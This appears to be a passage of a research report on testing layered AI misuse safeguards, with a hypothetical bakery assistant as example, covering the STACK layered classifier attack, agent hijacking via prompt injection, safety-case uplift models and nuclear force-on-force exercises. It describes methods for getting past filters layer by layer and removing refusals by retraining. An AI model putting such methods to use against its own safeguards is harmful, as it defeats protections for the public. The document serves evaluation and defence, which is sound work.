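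Even this pipeline lacked the account checks, user monitoring and bans of a whole product. Developing the stronger attack took at least 300,000 queries, judging by the published settings, and a company that noticed them could have closed the accounts long before the attack was ready. The version developed on a substitute would be harder to catch, because it needs at most 40 queries to the target per request. At the bakery, where five blocked attempts close an account, an attacker would need up to eight accounts per request.

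Neither attack needed a large budget. The stronger one used 507 hours on an H100, a graphics processor for AI work, and the other used 15. At an assumed $3 an hour, the computing cost about $1,500 and $45, not counting the researchers' time.

The percentages shouldn't be applied to current products, which have larger models and better classifiers. The pipeline's output filter also checked only complete answers, whereas many products check answers while the model is still writing them. McKenzie and colleagues expect that checking during writing would defeat the version of the attack developed on a substitute. They found vulnerabilities in Claude Opus 4 and GPT-5 by attacking layers separately, so the general problem wasn't limited to their pipeline. Anthropic and OpenAI have since replaced both models.

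### Agents and ordinary software

A refusal test wouldn't include requests to read an invoice or place an order, because the bakery wants its assistant to do both, but an agent can still cause harm while doing them.

In January 2025, the US AI Safety Institute, later renamed the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), published an early government test of this problem in *Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations*. "Hijacking" here means prompt injection that makes an agent take harmful actions. The institute tested an agent running on Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet in AgentDojo, an open-source collection of simulated workplaces where agents handle emails, bank transfers and travel bookings.

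The strongest existing attack hijacked the agent in 11% of cases. After red-teamers from the American and British institutes wrote new attacks for this agent, the best of them succeeded in 81%. Repeating attacks also raised the average success rate across a set of malicious tasks, from 57% to 80% over 25 attempts. The institute also added more serious tasks, such as running malicious code and copying out a database. An average over all tasks can hide how serious the successful attacks were, because it counts sending one unwanted email the same as handing over the customer list.

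These numbers are now out of date, but the test's main lesson is the same as STACK's. In both studies, a low score came from attacks that someone else had designed for another purpose. CAISI later used hijacking tests to compare models. In September 2025 it reported that agents based on DeepSeek's most secure model were on average 12 times more likely to follow malicious instructions than agents based on the American models it tested. The public agent competition that year used many more attackers, and Gray Swan (2026) now includes hidden instructions among the 17 benchmarks in its tracker.

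All of these tests use simulated workplaces, which makes them safe and repeatable. But the simulations leave out most of the software that surrounds an agent in a real company, and that software can contain the weakness.

*Lessons From Red Teaming 100 Generative AI Products* (Bullwinkel, Minnich and colleagues, 2025) draws on more than 80 operations by Microsoft's red team and reports failures of this kind. In one operation, the team tested an application that used AI to process videos. The application contained an outdated version of a common video-processing program, with a flaw that could let an attacker reach the company's internal systems. This type of flaw is familiar from ordinary computer security, and it would have been there even if the application's model had refused every harmful request.

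Other failures arise from connecting the model to other software. Suppose the bakery's assistant copies file names from invoices into an old accounting program, which opens whatever file it is given. The program was safe enough when only the accountant typed into it, and copying file names is part of the assistant's job. But once the two are connected, a stranger who writes an invoice can choose which files the program opens. Testing the assistant and the accounting program separately could miss this flaw.

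Bullwinkel and colleagues therefore advise red teams to start with what a system can do and where people use it, and to treat benchmarking as a separate activity. Their evidence, a set of lessons and selected cases, shows that such failures happen in real products, but it can't show how common they are or what share a component test would have caught.

### Scale AI's case for testing systems

Wang and colleagues build a general argument from this kind of experience, distinguishing between a model, a product and a system. A product is an application that uses the model. A system includes the deployed product, its users, the monitoring and the engineers who respond when something goes wrong.

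They argue that nobody can define harmful behaviour for a model in general. A tool for novelists may need to write a violent scene that a children's maths tutor should refuse. Testers should therefore attack a particular product and check whether it breaks its own safety rules. Tools also change the risk. An agent may be allowed to create a sensitive image and to send emails, but emailing that image to the wrong person would be a serious breach.

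They also call for more realistic attackers. An attack that needs unlimited queries is unrealistic against a hosted product, because the company can patch the weakness or ban the user. For a model whose weights anyone can download, tests usually assume too weak an attacker. Someone with the weights can retrain the model, and a little retraining is generally enough to remove its refusals. A determined attacker therefore doesn't need a jailbreak, so testing how well the model resists jailbreaks reveals little about the risk from that attacker.

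The system also has defences that a bare model lacks. Scale AI's summary lists monitoring a user's whole history and quickly repairing safeguards after they fail. The bakery could measure how long its staff take to notice a stolen recipe and block the method used to steal it, a delay that no test of the model or its filters would measure.

This is a position paper, so it offers reasons and examples rather than a new experiment. STACK's layered attack has since weakened Wang and colleagues' claim that input and output filters make single-message attacks easier to stop than attacks over a conversation. The attack used single messages and got past filters on both sides of the model. Long conversations are still a gap in testing, though. Business Standard reports that Anthropic made a similar complaint in November 2026, arguing that single prompts and refusal rates may not reveal how models behave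 as a conversation develops.

A drawback of testing against a product's own rules is that the tests can miss harms the rules omit. Wang and colleagues point out that a company may profit from an unhealthily addictive AI companion. If its safety rules don't mention addiction, the product could pass every test the researchers propose, so some requirements have to come from outside the company.

The other obstacle is the engineering work. A realistic test of an agent needs simulated websites, accounts, documents and sometimes other agents, and building these takes far more work than sending prompts to a model. Wang and colleagues accept that many simulations will be simpler than the real environment, and ask testers to report how they differ.

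### Refusals by the model and blocks by the interface

A public ranking from December 2026 shows how much a score can depend on what counts as part of the tested system. Artificial Analysis, a company that compares AI models, introduced the ranking, called the Safety Index, in *Toward a safer future* (2026). The index combines five evaluations, including a version of Scale AI's Fortress and a new set of common adversarial techniques. It covers harms that nearly everybody condemns and leaves out matters of judgement such as bias and manipulation. NVIDIA and Microsoft developed the risk categories it uses, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *NVIDIA and Microsoft Develop New AI Risk Controls for Open Models* (2026).

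Each score combines the share of harmful requests refused with the share of harmless ones answered, and gives refusals more weight. Fortress reports the two separately, which is more useful for a buyer who cares mainly about one of them.

Artificial Analysis also looks separately at refusals by the model and refusals by the API, the interface through which customers' software reaches it. Testers can tell them apart when the interface returns a notice that it blocked the request instead of an answer from the model. Suppose the bakery sends 100 harmful requests to two assistants, and five get through on each:

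| | Assistant A | Assistant B |
|---|---|---|
| Blocked by the interface | 90 | 10 |
| Refused by the model | 5 | 85 |
| Answered | 5 | 5 |

The totals are identical, but B would probably still refuse most requests if its interface stopped blocking. A's model refused only half of the requests that reached it. That doesn't prove the model is weak, because only ten requests reached it, and they were the hardest for its filter to recognise. The breakdown shows that A depends heavily on one layer, so the bakery should ask A's developer for a test with that layer off.

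STACK advises companies to make all refusals look alike, which withholds useful information from attackers but also from outside testers. Companies can avoid most of the problem by giving approved evaluators the internal records and showing everyone else the same refusal.

The index tests closed and open models under different conditions. Artificial Analysis reaches closed models through their developers' interfaces, with whatever safeguards those include, but runs open models on its own computers without safety classifiers. So the ranking compares complete or nearly complete products with bare models.

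Artificial Analysis justifies this as a simulation of what a motivated attacker could do. That is reasonable for misuse, since someone who downloads a model to cause harm doesn't have to install a filter. Wang and colleagues' reasoning implies that the test is even lenient towards open models, because the attacker could also retrain them. But the bakery isn't trying to misuse its own assistant, and if it ran an open model behind good filters, the assistant would resist attacks better than the score suggests. iAfrica reports that open models also fared worst in Gray Swan's tests of agents. A company that hosts an open model has to supply protections that a closed model's provider may already include.

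### When the whole is stronger than a part

A full system can stop attacks that one of its components doesn't. In STACK, one of the earlier attacks often got harmful answers from the bare model, but none of its attempts got past the two classifiers. Testing only the model's refusals would have made the pipeline look vulnerable to an attack that it blocked every time. In OpenAI's CyberGym test of GPT-5.6 Sol, a commercial product, the strengthened safeguards similarly stopped a jailbreak that the model alone didn't resist.

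Developers can reasonably rely on the outer layers, because training a model to refuse more often may also make it refuse honest questions, and a separate classifier is easier to update. But they should know that they are relying on those layers. A filter can fail because of a configuration error, and someone who steals the weights can run the model without the filters. The component test shows how much protection would remain in those cases, even when the full-system test finds no way in.

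Sending fixed prompts to a complete product falls somewhere between testing components and attacking the whole system. MLCommons' *Benchmark for general-purpose AI chat model* uses this kind of test and states its limits. The test covers only listed hazards, uses artificial single prompts, and bases good grades on comparison with other available models, so a high grade doesn't mean a product is free of risk.

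| Test | What it can establish | What it can't establish |
|---|---|---|
| Classifier on labelled examples | How often it misses harmful examples and blocks harmless ones | How well it resists an attacker who adapts; how many of its blocks are mistakes in live use |
| Model's refusals with filters off | How much protection remains if the filters fail | Whether an attack would get through the product |
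| Monitor on recorded incidents | Whether it flags incidents like those already known | Whether an attacker can avoid it; whether staff respond in time |
| Fixed prompts sent to a live product | Changes over time and differences between products on those prompts | Which layer caused a change; resistance to new attacks or long conversations |
| Attack on a model with its filters | Whether those layers hold together against the attacks used | The effect of bans, user monitoring, tools and surrounding software |
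| Full-system attack evaluation | Whether attackers with stated skill, access and budget got through this version | How strong the hidden layers are; that no other attack exists |

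## Can component results be combined into a verdict on the whole?

Suppose the bakery tests its assistant's input filter, trained refusals and output filter separately, and finds that each misses 10% of attacks. To combine these results into one figure for the whole product without paying for a full-system test, it would need to know how often the layers miss the same attacks, which the separate tests don't measure.

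### Multiplying the miss rates

If the three layers fail independently, the chance that an attack gets past all of them is

0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.001

or 0.1%. This is the arithmetic behind defence in depth, and it explains how several mediocre layers can make a strong defence. Dung and Mai (2025), in *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*, give a more extreme example. A single safeguard that fails 1% of the time leaves a 1% risk. Ten safeguards that each fail 10% of the time leave a risk of one in ten billion, provided they fail independently. If all ten fail in exactly the same conditions, the risk is 10%, and nine of them add nothing.

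Dung and Mai also examined seven techniques for making AI models behave safely and seven conditions under which such techniques might fail. They tentatively concluded that many of the techniques share failure conditions, though to varying degrees. Their analysis is theoretical and leaves out filters and account bans, so it gives no figure for a product like the bakery's.

Their advice on priorities still applies. A layer that fails in different conditions from the existing ones can be worth more than a layer that fails less often. Suppose the bakery has a filter that misses 10% of attacks and wants to add a second. One candidate also misses 10%, including half the attacks that the first filter misses, so 5% of attacks would get past both. Another candidate misses 20%, independently of the first filter, so only 2% would get past both, which makes it the better choice despite its worse test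 score.

### Common-cause failure

In a common-cause failure, one cause defeats several supposedly separate safeguards at once. Rausand and Lundteigen's lecture slides on reliability engineering, *Common Cause Failures (CCFs)*, divide that cause into a root cause, which is the basic fault, and a coupling factor, which is whatever the components have in common that exposes them all to the fault. For example, two pressure sensors may both miss a dangerous rise in pressure because the pipe connection they share has clogged. The clog is the root cause and the shared connection is the coupling factor.

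At the bakery, the root cause might be that nobody wrote example attacks in Welsh. The coupling factor would be that the developer used the same examples to train the model and both filters.

The most common way to include failures with a shared cause in a calculation is the beta-factor model, which K. N. Fleming introduced in 1975. It splits each component's failures into those that are independent and those that have a shared cause. The beta factor, β, is the fraction that have a shared cause. Engineers use the model for equipment that breaks down over time, but the same split works for attacks that a filter misses.

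If a tenth of each layer's misses have a shared cause, β is 0.1, and the calculation for the bakery's three layers is:

- Independent misses in each layer: 0.9 × 10% = 9%
- Misses shared by all three layers: 0.1 × 10% = 1%
- Attacks that get past everything: 0.09³ + 0.01 = 0.000729 + 0.01 ≈ 1.07%

This is more than ten times the 0.1% for independent layers. Almost all of it comes from the shared misses, which extra layers of the same kind don't reduce.

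| Layers, each missing 10% | Independent | β = 5% | β = 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1% | 1.40% | 1.81% |
| 3 | 0.1% | 0.59% | 1.07% |
| 4 | 0.01% | 0.51% | 1.01% |

With three layers and a β of 10%, the bakery would gain far more from halving the overlap than from buying a fourth layer.

This model is crude. It assumes a shared cause always defeats every layer, but the AI model might still refuse a Welsh request that got past the two filters. Fleming's original version also assumed identical components, and a filter differs from a trained refusal.

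The harder problem is choosing β. IEC 61508, an international standard for electronic safety systems, has a checklist of 37 questions for choosing it. The answers give a β between 0.5% and 5% for the logic units that process signals, and between 1% and 10% for sensors and the parts that act on the result, such as valves. Rausand and Lundteigen report complaints that many of the questions are ambiguous and that the scores seem arbitrary. An older checklist allows values up to 30%.

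These ranges come from industrial equipment, and AI layers may have more in common than two valves do. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) examines the risks when AI models write, review and attack software. It describes a new version of a 1980s experiment in which Knight and Leveson tested whether programs that people had written separately would fail independently. For the new version, Ron, Baudry and Monperrus had AI coding agents produce 48 programs from the original specification, using 23 models and three programming languages. Many of the programs failed in the same way.

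*Builder, Defender, Breaker* also cites evidence that models' errors become more correlated as the models become more capable. Neither finding is about safety filters. But many AI products use closely related models to answer requests, filter them and judge the results, so a β of 10% is not a cautious assumption.

A developer can measure the overlap. The bakery's supplier could run the same 1,000 attacks against each layer with the others switched off, then count the attacks that beat all three. It should expect about one if the layers are independent and about 11 if β is 10%. But the result applies only to those 1,000 attacks, and a real attacker will try others.

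### Why attackers do better than the arithmetic suggests

Equipment fails more or less at random, so a power station's safety system with a 1.07% chance of failing when needed will work about 99 times out of 100. But an attacker chooses the input. If 1.07% of attacks get past every layer, an attacker who tries them at random needs about 93 attempts on average to find one that works. The attacker can then reuse that attack, and the defence will fail almost every time.

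Against a persistent attacker, then, the layers mostly determine how long it takes to find a working attack. Three independent layers seem to require about 1,000 attempts, but the attacker needs only about 30 if the product reveals which layer blocked each attempt and the attack has a separate part aimed at each layer. The attacker can change the first part until it gets past the first layer, which takes about ten attempts, then keep that part and do the same for the other two.

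This calculation assumes that the parts don't interfere with each other, though the parts of STACK's layered attack sometimes did.

According to the 2025 *International AI Safety Report*, methods such as defence in depth are unlikely to be enough on their own because they focus on preventing accidents. Layers outside the AI product can help, since an input that gets past a model doesn't get past the company that sells laboratory materials. RAND (2026) proposes nine varied measures in *Building a Defense-in-Depth Biosecurity Strategy for the AI Era*. Three restrict access to dangerous information and AI tools, and one expands the screening of biological materials and the customers who buy them. Three aim to deter attacks through early warning, identification of the culprit and rapid response to outbreaks. Two monitor AI use and share warning signs between companies and governments.

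RAND also argues that different attackers call for different defences. Losing access to materials may stop a lone individual, while a well-funded group can work around that barrier and may respond more to the risk of getting caught. A single miss rate for the whole defence would hide how its effectiveness varies by attacker.

### A safety case based on delay

In *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse*, Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues (2025) estimate how long a hypothetical developer's safeguards would delay an attacker, then how much harm that delay would prevent. The team, which included researchers from AISI, used this method instead of multiplying miss rates.

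The developer has an AI assistant that could help people cause large-scale harm without safeguards. The attackers it considers are novices with little relevant experience and less than $30,000 to spend. The developer wants to show that the expected harm from releasing the assistant with safeguards stays below a threshold. The argument has six steps.

1. Experts build a set of harmful requests. The set should cover each stage of the route to harm, in the proportions a real attacker would need. The people who develop the safeguards don't see it, so they can't tune the safeguards to it.
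2. Red-team members try to get answers to these requests. They can tackle the requests in any order, reword them or split them up. A grader scores each answer from 0 (no help) to 1 (as helpful as the unprotected assistant). The result for each person is a curve that shows how many requests they have fulfilled after a given amount of time.
3. The developer adjusts the curves for safeguards that it tests separately, such as account bans. During the main test nobody loses an account, but testers learn when they would have been banned and take a time penalty. A second red team measures how long it takes to get a new account past the identity checks, and this sets the size of the penalty.
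4. The developer combines the curves and extends them beyond the end of the test. This gives an estimate of the time an attacker needs for any number of requests.
5. An uplift model converts this delay into expected harm. "Uplift" means the extra help that attackers get from the assistant, compared with having no assistant.
6. After release, the developer keeps testing and updates the estimate. If the risk is heading above the threshold, it has one month to repair the safeguards or restrict access.

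The separate ban test is a practical compromise. Testers who kept losing their accounts would spend less time looking for jailbreaks, and the results would vary more. AISI's *Making safeguard evaluations actionable* explains that testing all the safeguards at once is often difficult. But the red team still tests the filters and the model's refusals together, so the developer doesn't need a β for them.

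The uplift model starts from three estimates: the number of attempts per year (*a*), the damage from each success (*D*), and the chance that an attempt succeeds. That chance depends on how long the attacker keeps going, so the model averages it over attackers with different amounts of patience:

expected harm = *a* × *D* × average chance of success

To include the safeguards, the model assumes that they slow attackers down without otherwise changing what they do. Suppose an attacker can use *Q* answers a day, so *r* answers take *r*/*Q* days with an unprotected assistant. If getting those answers past the safeguards takes another *E*(*r*) days, then

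chance of success after *r*/*Q* + *E*(*r*) days with safeguards = chance after *r*/*Q* days without them

The uplift is the expected harm with the protected assistant minus the expected harm with no assistant.

### A worked example

Suppose the bakery's secret is now its whole production method, which a rival can piece together only from many answers. She can use one answer a day, because she bakes a test batch after each. Ten rivals try every year. Five give up after 20 days, three after 40 and two after 80. Each success costs the bakery $100,000 in sales.

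Experts estimate that each day of experimenting adds 0.1 percentage points to a rival's chance of success without the assistant and 1 point with an unprotected assistant. In the red-team test, each answer takes three days to extract. Testers would also have lost an account for every two answers, and in the separate ban test a new account takes two days to set up. Bans therefore add one day per answer, for a total delay of four days per answer.

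A rival now needs five days per answer, four to get it and one to use it. In 20 days she makes as much progress as she would have made in four days with the unprotected assistant, so her chance of success is 4%. For the rivals who last 40 and 80 days, the chances are 8% and 16%. The expected number of successes per year is

5 × 0.04 + 3 × 0.08 + 2 × 0.16 = 0.76

which costs the bakery $76,000. The same calculation with no assistant gives 0.38 successes and a loss of $38,000, so the assistant adds $38,000 a year. If the bakery has set its threshold at $50,000 of added losses, it can release the product.

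The table also includes a product with a different weakness. Its attackers get nothing for 20 days, then find a universal jailbreak and face no further delay.

| Situation | Successes per year | Expected loss | Added by the assistant |
|---|---|---|---|
| No assistant | 0.38 | $38,000 | – |
| Assistant without safeguards | 3.8 | $380,000 | $342,000 |
| Four days' delay per answer | 0.76 | $76,000 | $38,000 |
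| Universal jailbreak after 20 days | 1.8 | $180,000 | $142,000 |

If the red team had stopped on day 19, it would have extracted four answers from the first product and none from the second. The second would have looked safer, although its expected losses are more than twice as high. The outcome can therefore depend on the fourth step, in which the developer extends the curves beyond the test. Clymer and colleagues recommend continuous testing partly because this extrapolation is difficult.

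### The weakest assumptions

Clymer and colleagues list six assumptions behind the uplift model. They accept that some are false, but argue that a developer can make all of them conservative, meaning that any error overstates the risk. This is harder for some assumptions than for others.

One assumption is that the number of attempts stays fixed. An AI assistant might encourage people who would never have tried without it, and RAND's lead author Steph Guerra says that AI is lowering "motivational barriers" to biological attacks as well as technical ones. In the bakery example, each rival with access to the protected assistant costs the bakery $7,600 a year on average. If the assistant attracts two more rivals, the total rises to $91,200. The assistant accounts for $53,200 of that, which is over the threshold.

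The model also assumes that attackers make the same requests, in the same order, as they would with an unprotected assistant. A sensible rival who has to wait four days for each answer would look up easy things in a cookbook and use the assistant only for what she can't find elsewhere, so she would make more progress per answer than the model predicts. A developer can allow for this by assuming that each answer helps the attacker more, but must then estimate how much more.

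Adding the ban delay to the other delays assumes they don't affect each other. Suppose the bakery gives trusted suppliers looser filters and exempts them from automatic bans. A rival who steals one supplier's login gets around both safeguards. This is a common-cause failure, and neither the main test nor the ban test would find it if both teams used ordinary customer accounts.

The red team must also be at least as good as the attackers it represents. In the example, its members must be more skilled on average than novices and have the same resources, including money to buy jailbreaks on the black market. The developer pays them for success and doesn't give them shares in the company, because shareholders might prefer a favourable result. These rules are sensible but may not be enough once a product has millions of users, because the best attacker among them may be much better than the average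 red-team member and can share a jailbreak with the others.

Finally, the calculation covers only the route to harm the developer chose to study. The safety case separately claims that the assistant can't raise the risk above the threshold in any other way, based on expert judgement about capability test results. At the bakery, the $38,000 estimate covers only rivals who question the assistant, so an attack by the dismissed head of IT, who has different skills and knowledge, needs a separate estimate.

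### Updating the estimate after release

Clymer and colleagues acknowledge that the one-month deadline for repairs is arbitrary, but they show how a developer could check whether such a deadline is short enough. They simulated a product whose safeguards suddenly stop working because somebody releases a universal jailbreak. In the simulation, attackers who are partway through an attempt speed up, and the expected harm rises gradually, crossing the threshold after three months.

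The developer would therefore have two months to notice the jailbreak and one month to respond. Noticing may be harder, because a bounty can miss jailbreaks that their owners keep secret, so the example developer also buys jailbreaks on the black market when a novice could afford them.

The three months also depend on the kind of harm. The developer has time to react if an attacker needs months of laboratory work, but not if the attacker can do the damage in a few days. Clymer and colleagues leave fast attacks as an open problem. They also say that this kind of argument is hard to make when a few answers are enough to cause serious harm, which is true of the bakery's original secret, a single recipe.

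### GovAI's proposal for a common standard

In the safety case, the developer chooses the attackers, the threshold and the experts, so two companies could follow the same six steps and produce results that nobody can compare. GovAI's *Towards a Common Standard for Evaluating Frontier AI Safeguards Against Biological Misuse*, from June 2026, proposes more uniform reporting. The paper has had extensive feedback but no formal peer review.

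GovAI wants companies to report results on shared benchmarks, with separate figures for each category of biological risk and for harmless requests that the safeguards block. Companies would also report how easily an attacker can bypass the safeguards and what the model can do afterwards. The requirements would become stricter as models become more capable of helping with biology.

The most important recommendation for combining results is to assess each major deployment configuration instead of each model. A company may sell the same model through a public chat service, a programming interface and another company's platform, with different safeguards on each. The stolen supplier login shows why the bakery's assistant needs one assessment for customers and another for trusted suppliers. GovAI supports special access for vetted researchers but wants extra oversight wherever a company relaxes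 the model's restrictions for them.

A good result for a hosted model doesn't carry over to a version that anyone can download. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026) points out that the developer can no longer monitor or filter the downloadable version. The review also recommends testing an AI agent and its tools as one configuration.

GovAI observes that current evaluations focus on safeguards around the model and don't cover all the others, such as access controls and monitoring after release. It outlines questions for assessing all these safeguards and suggests combining the answers into "safeguard levels" that indicate whether a deployment is adequately protected against different kinds of attacker.

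A level for each kind of attacker would be more informative than a single grade, but its usefulness would depend heavily on how evaluators combine the answers. If they average the scores, excellent identity checks could make up for a useless output filter, even though the checks do nothing against an attacker who has stolen a login. If they use the lowest score, a product gets no credit for a strong layer that compensates for a weak one. Both rules ignore whether the layers fail together. GovAI offers only a sketch, so any finished standard would still have to solve this problem, preferably by requiring some attacks on the whole configuration.

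### Is an uncertain number better than none?

Clymer and colleagues call their uplift model a "toy model with highly uncertain parameters". Much of the evidence in their safety case consists of expert assessments, including estimates of the number of attempts and the damage from each success. If these estimates are guesses, the final figure will be imprecise even if the red-team measurements are precise, and stating it in dollars or deaths may make it look more scientific than it is.

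They reply that an uncertain model is generally more helpful than no model. They also suggest cautious estimates, but warn that too much caution leads to false alarms and unnecessary burdens on companies. Caution builds up quickly because the formula multiplies its inputs. If a developer triples its best guesses for the number of attempts, the chance of success and the damage, the estimate of harm becomes 27 times as high.

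Published practice has been less ambitious than the example. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, says in its *FMF Technical Report on Mitigations* (2025) that developers have begun exploring ways to use safeguard tests to estimate the remaining risk. An undated forum post, *AI companies have started saying safeguards are load-bearing*, compares what four companies had published about their safeguards against biological misuse. The post says OpenAI and especially Anthropic had given decent evidence that their safeguards were robust, but not a full safety case. Google DeepMind's report contained almost no information about its safeguards, and xAI mentioned "filters" without explaining them.

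The reply to the critics is convincing as long as nobody treats the final figure as a measurement. When a model's inputs are stated, outsiders can change one and see whether the decision changes, which they can't do if a company writes only "our safeguards are robust." The bakery's most useful result is that two extra rivals a year would reverse the decision to release the assistant. The bakery should therefore find out how many rivals it has before it pays for more red-teaming.

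## What can be borrowed from the protection of nuclear plants and other hazardous sites?

The bakery chose its own attackers, threshold and test when it decided whether to release its assistant. The owner of an American nuclear power plant can't make those choices. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which licenses the plants, decides what kind of attacker their guards must be able to stop, and a mock assault force regularly tests whether they can.

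AI testers could borrow a lot from this system and from other hazardous industries. But many of the practices are designed for a few attackers who have to turn up in person, whereas many people can attack a product on the internet remotely.

### An official attacker

The NRC's design basis threat describes the attacker that a site must withstand. One version covers radiological sabotage, which means damaging a site in a way that could release radiation, and another covers the theft of nuclear material. Power plants must protect against sabotage, and two fuel factories must protect against both.

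A general description of the attacks that nuclear plants must defend against is public. *§ 73.1 Purpose and scope*, in the online edition of US federal regulations (eCFR), lists well-trained attackers who are willing to die, may split into several groups, and carry automatic weapons and explosives. An insider may help them by passing on information, disabling alarms or joining the attack. The list also includes vehicle bombs on land or water, an internal threat and a cyber attack. The number of attackers, their exact weapons and the size of the bombs are secret, but plant operators know them because they have to design defences against such attacks.

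The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, explains in *Nuclear Power Plants* (2006) how the NRC revised the threat that plants must defend against after the attacks of September 2001. NRC specialists studied intelligence reports and screened each weapon or tactic by asking which groups had used it, in what kind of country, and how easily attackers could get it. They set the number of attackers within the size range of most known terrorist cells. The NRC's commissioners then made the final decision.

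GAO found the process generally logical, with two weaknesses. The specialists dropped some weapons from their draft after the nuclear industry objected, partly on grounds of cost. NRC officials said that further analysis had led to the changes, but GAO thought the process made it look as if the industry's objections had. The commissioners also left out two weapons that the specialists considered plausible, because they judged that a private guard force could not reasonably be expected to defend against them, but they had no written criteria for making that judgment.

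The design basis threat is less severe than the worst attack anyone can imagine. It excludes attacks from the air, and operators don't have to defend against an enemy state.

An official definition of the attacker would be useful in AI testing, where developers usually write their own requirements. For example, a regulator could require every bakery's assistant to withstand a rival with 50 accounts, 40 hours of skilled work and every jailbreak published online, which would make the bakeries' results easier to compare. The regulator could publish the list of the attacker's resources but keep the test requests secret, so that developers couldn't train their models on them.

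If AI companies help to define the attacker, though, the definition may drift towards whatever their safeguards can already stop. GAO's recommendations to the NRC would help here too. GAO wanted the NRC to separate the staff who assess the threat from the consultation with industry, and to set explicit criteria for what is unreasonable to defend against.

The number of attackers is harder to copy from the nuclear version, because a plant prepares for a single coordinated assault, while thousands of people acting independently can attack an AI product at the same time. An AI version would need to state how many attackers to expect and what each can do.

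A threat description for AI would also need more frequent revision than the one for nuclear plants. NRC staff review the threat twice a year, but the agency revised its description only twice between 1977 and 2003, once to add vehicle bombs and once after September 2001. A list of AI attack methods could be out of date within months. A requirement to withstand "any publicly available attack tool" would last longer, although testers would have to keep track of which tools are available.

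It's also unclear who would be responsible for defending against attackers beyond the official limit. A plant's operator can expect the government to deal with a foreign army, but an AI company may face a foreign intelligence service that uses ordinary customer accounts.

### Attacking a plant to test it

In a force-on-force exercise, mock attackers assault a working plant and its guards try to stop them. *Recommendations for Revising the Security Baseline Inspection Program* (King, 2026), an NRC staff paper to the commissioners, cites the law that requires these exercises. The NRC must hold them at least once every three years, simulate the design basis threat as fully as practicable, and limit conflicts of interest that could influence the result.

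NRC's *Report to Congress on the Security Inspection Program for Commercial Power Reactors* describes how the exercises worked in 2025:

1. Inspectors walk around the site and play through possible attacks on a model of it. They then design attacks on its likely weak points, with advice from active-duty members of the US Special Operations Command.
2. The operator provides two guard forces. One plays in the exercise while the other continues to protect the plant.
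3. The mock attackers try to reach a "target set", the smallest combination of equipment or operator actions whose loss would probably damage the reactor core or expose the spent fuel. Electronic equipment simulates gunfire and explosions, and controllers oversee the exercise.
4. Inspectors put the result in one of four categories.
5. If they find a serious weakness, the operator puts temporary protection in place where needed and then works on a permanent repair.

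The categories would suit AI tests better than a simple pass or fail.

| Result | Meaning at a nuclear plant | Exercises in 2025 | Possible equivalent at the bakery |
|---|---|---|---|
| Effective | The guards carry out the approved protective strategy | 30 | The testers lose their accounts before they learn anything secret |
| Marginal | The attackers "destroy" part of a target set but not all of it | 1 | The testers get half the recipe |
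| Ineffective | The guards don't show that they can carry out the strategy | 2 | The testers get the whole recipe |
| Indeterminate | Something unusual distorts the result | 0 | The abuse team recognises the testers' names and bans them |

The last category is especially useful because, without it, the bakery might count the ban as a success even though its staff wouldn't recognise a real attacker's name.

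An operator whose exercise was ineffective had to correct the problem, but every such exercise from 2018 to 2025 led only to a "green" regulatory finding. Green is the lowest of four grades and means very low significance.

A few exercises are also weak evidence about a single plant. If a plant's guards would lose one exercise in five, they would still win two in a row 64% of the time. King argued for keeping two exercises in each inspection, partly because a single exercise may end quickly or test only one route of attack. The commissioners chose a single exercise, which the same guards would win 80% of the time. AI testers can repeat most attacks thousands of times, so they have less reason to rely on small samples.

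### What advance notice did to the results

The NRC began its exercises in 1991 and ran them about once every eight years at each plant until September 2001. GAO's *Nuclear Regulatory Commission* (2003) reviewed the reports on 80 evaluations, each of which could include several exercises. Operators had up to 12 months' notice, and many used it to hire more guards, build barriers or add training. According to one NRC official, operators used more guards than the plant's security plan called for in 52 of the first 55 evaluations, with an average increase of 80%.

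The extra preparation seems to have helped. Attackers won at least one exercise at 10 of the 45 plants that had strengthened their defences (22%), compared with 19 of the 35 that hadn't (54%). If the two groups were otherwise similar, which they may not have been, roughly 43 of the 80 plants would have failed with their normal defences, instead of 29. But an operator could legally remove the extra guards after the test, and the results would then apply to defences that no longer existed.

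The attackers were also too weak. Operators chose them from off-duty guards and managers, who had no training in terrorist tactics and sometimes had an interest in losing. Most carried rubber guns, so controllers had to judge who had been shot. NRC (2003) objected to the review as a whole, complaining in a letter to Congress that GAO had misrepresented the high level of security at the plants and overlooked substantial improvements.

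The NRC later fixed many of these problems. Its 2024 *Backgrounder on Force-on-Force Security Inspections* describes a mock attack force trained to NRC standards and kept separate from the plant's guards. Operators still get advance notice, because an unannounced mock assault could get someone shot and operators need time to arrange the second guard force. That notice can still give the guards useful information. In one exercise that GAO observed for its 2006 report, details of the planned attack weren't properly protected, which may have helped the guards perform better.

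AI testers can avoid most of this. They can use ordinary accounts and don't face armed guards, so they can test the live product without warning the staff who look for abuse. One or two trusted people at the company need to know about the test so they can stop it if it threatens real customers. They also need a record of the testers' accounts so they can distinguish the test from a real attack afterwards.

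If a company does get notice of a test, the US Department of Energy's practice at its own nuclear sites is worth copying. GAO found that the department let sites strengthen their defences before an exercise but required them to keep the improvements, and sent inspectors back to check. The bakery's equivalent would be a rule that any filter settings used in the test must stay in the product, with later checks to confirm that they are still in place.

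A test every three years also suits a site that changes slowly. If a developer updates its assistant every month, such a test would cover one version in 36. AI tests should therefore follow important changes instead of a fixed schedule, so somebody has to decide which changes are important. At the time of GAO's 2003 review, nuclear operators could change their security plans without telling the NRC if they believed the change didn't make the plan less effective. An AI developer could work under a similar rule for small updates, but it can't judge the effect of an update as reliably as an operator can judge the effect of changing a fence, so outsiders should check a random sample of these updates.

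Even in nuclear security, the fast-changing part, cybersecurity, seems to cause the most trouble. It accounted for 41 of the 61 security findings at power plants in 2025. The NRC expects this number to fall as operators' programmes mature. It is also moving cybersecurity inspections from every two years to every three years, although King's paper acknowledges that this could delay the discovery of problems.

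### Handing the test to the operator

In April 2026 the NRC's commissioners approved a major change to the exercises. *Staff Requirements* (Safford, 2026), the memo that records their decision, gives operators a larger role in designing the attacks and describes results in terms of learning and correcting weaknesses. After the current three-year cycle ends in 2028, the NRC is to observe a single exercise that the operator runs.

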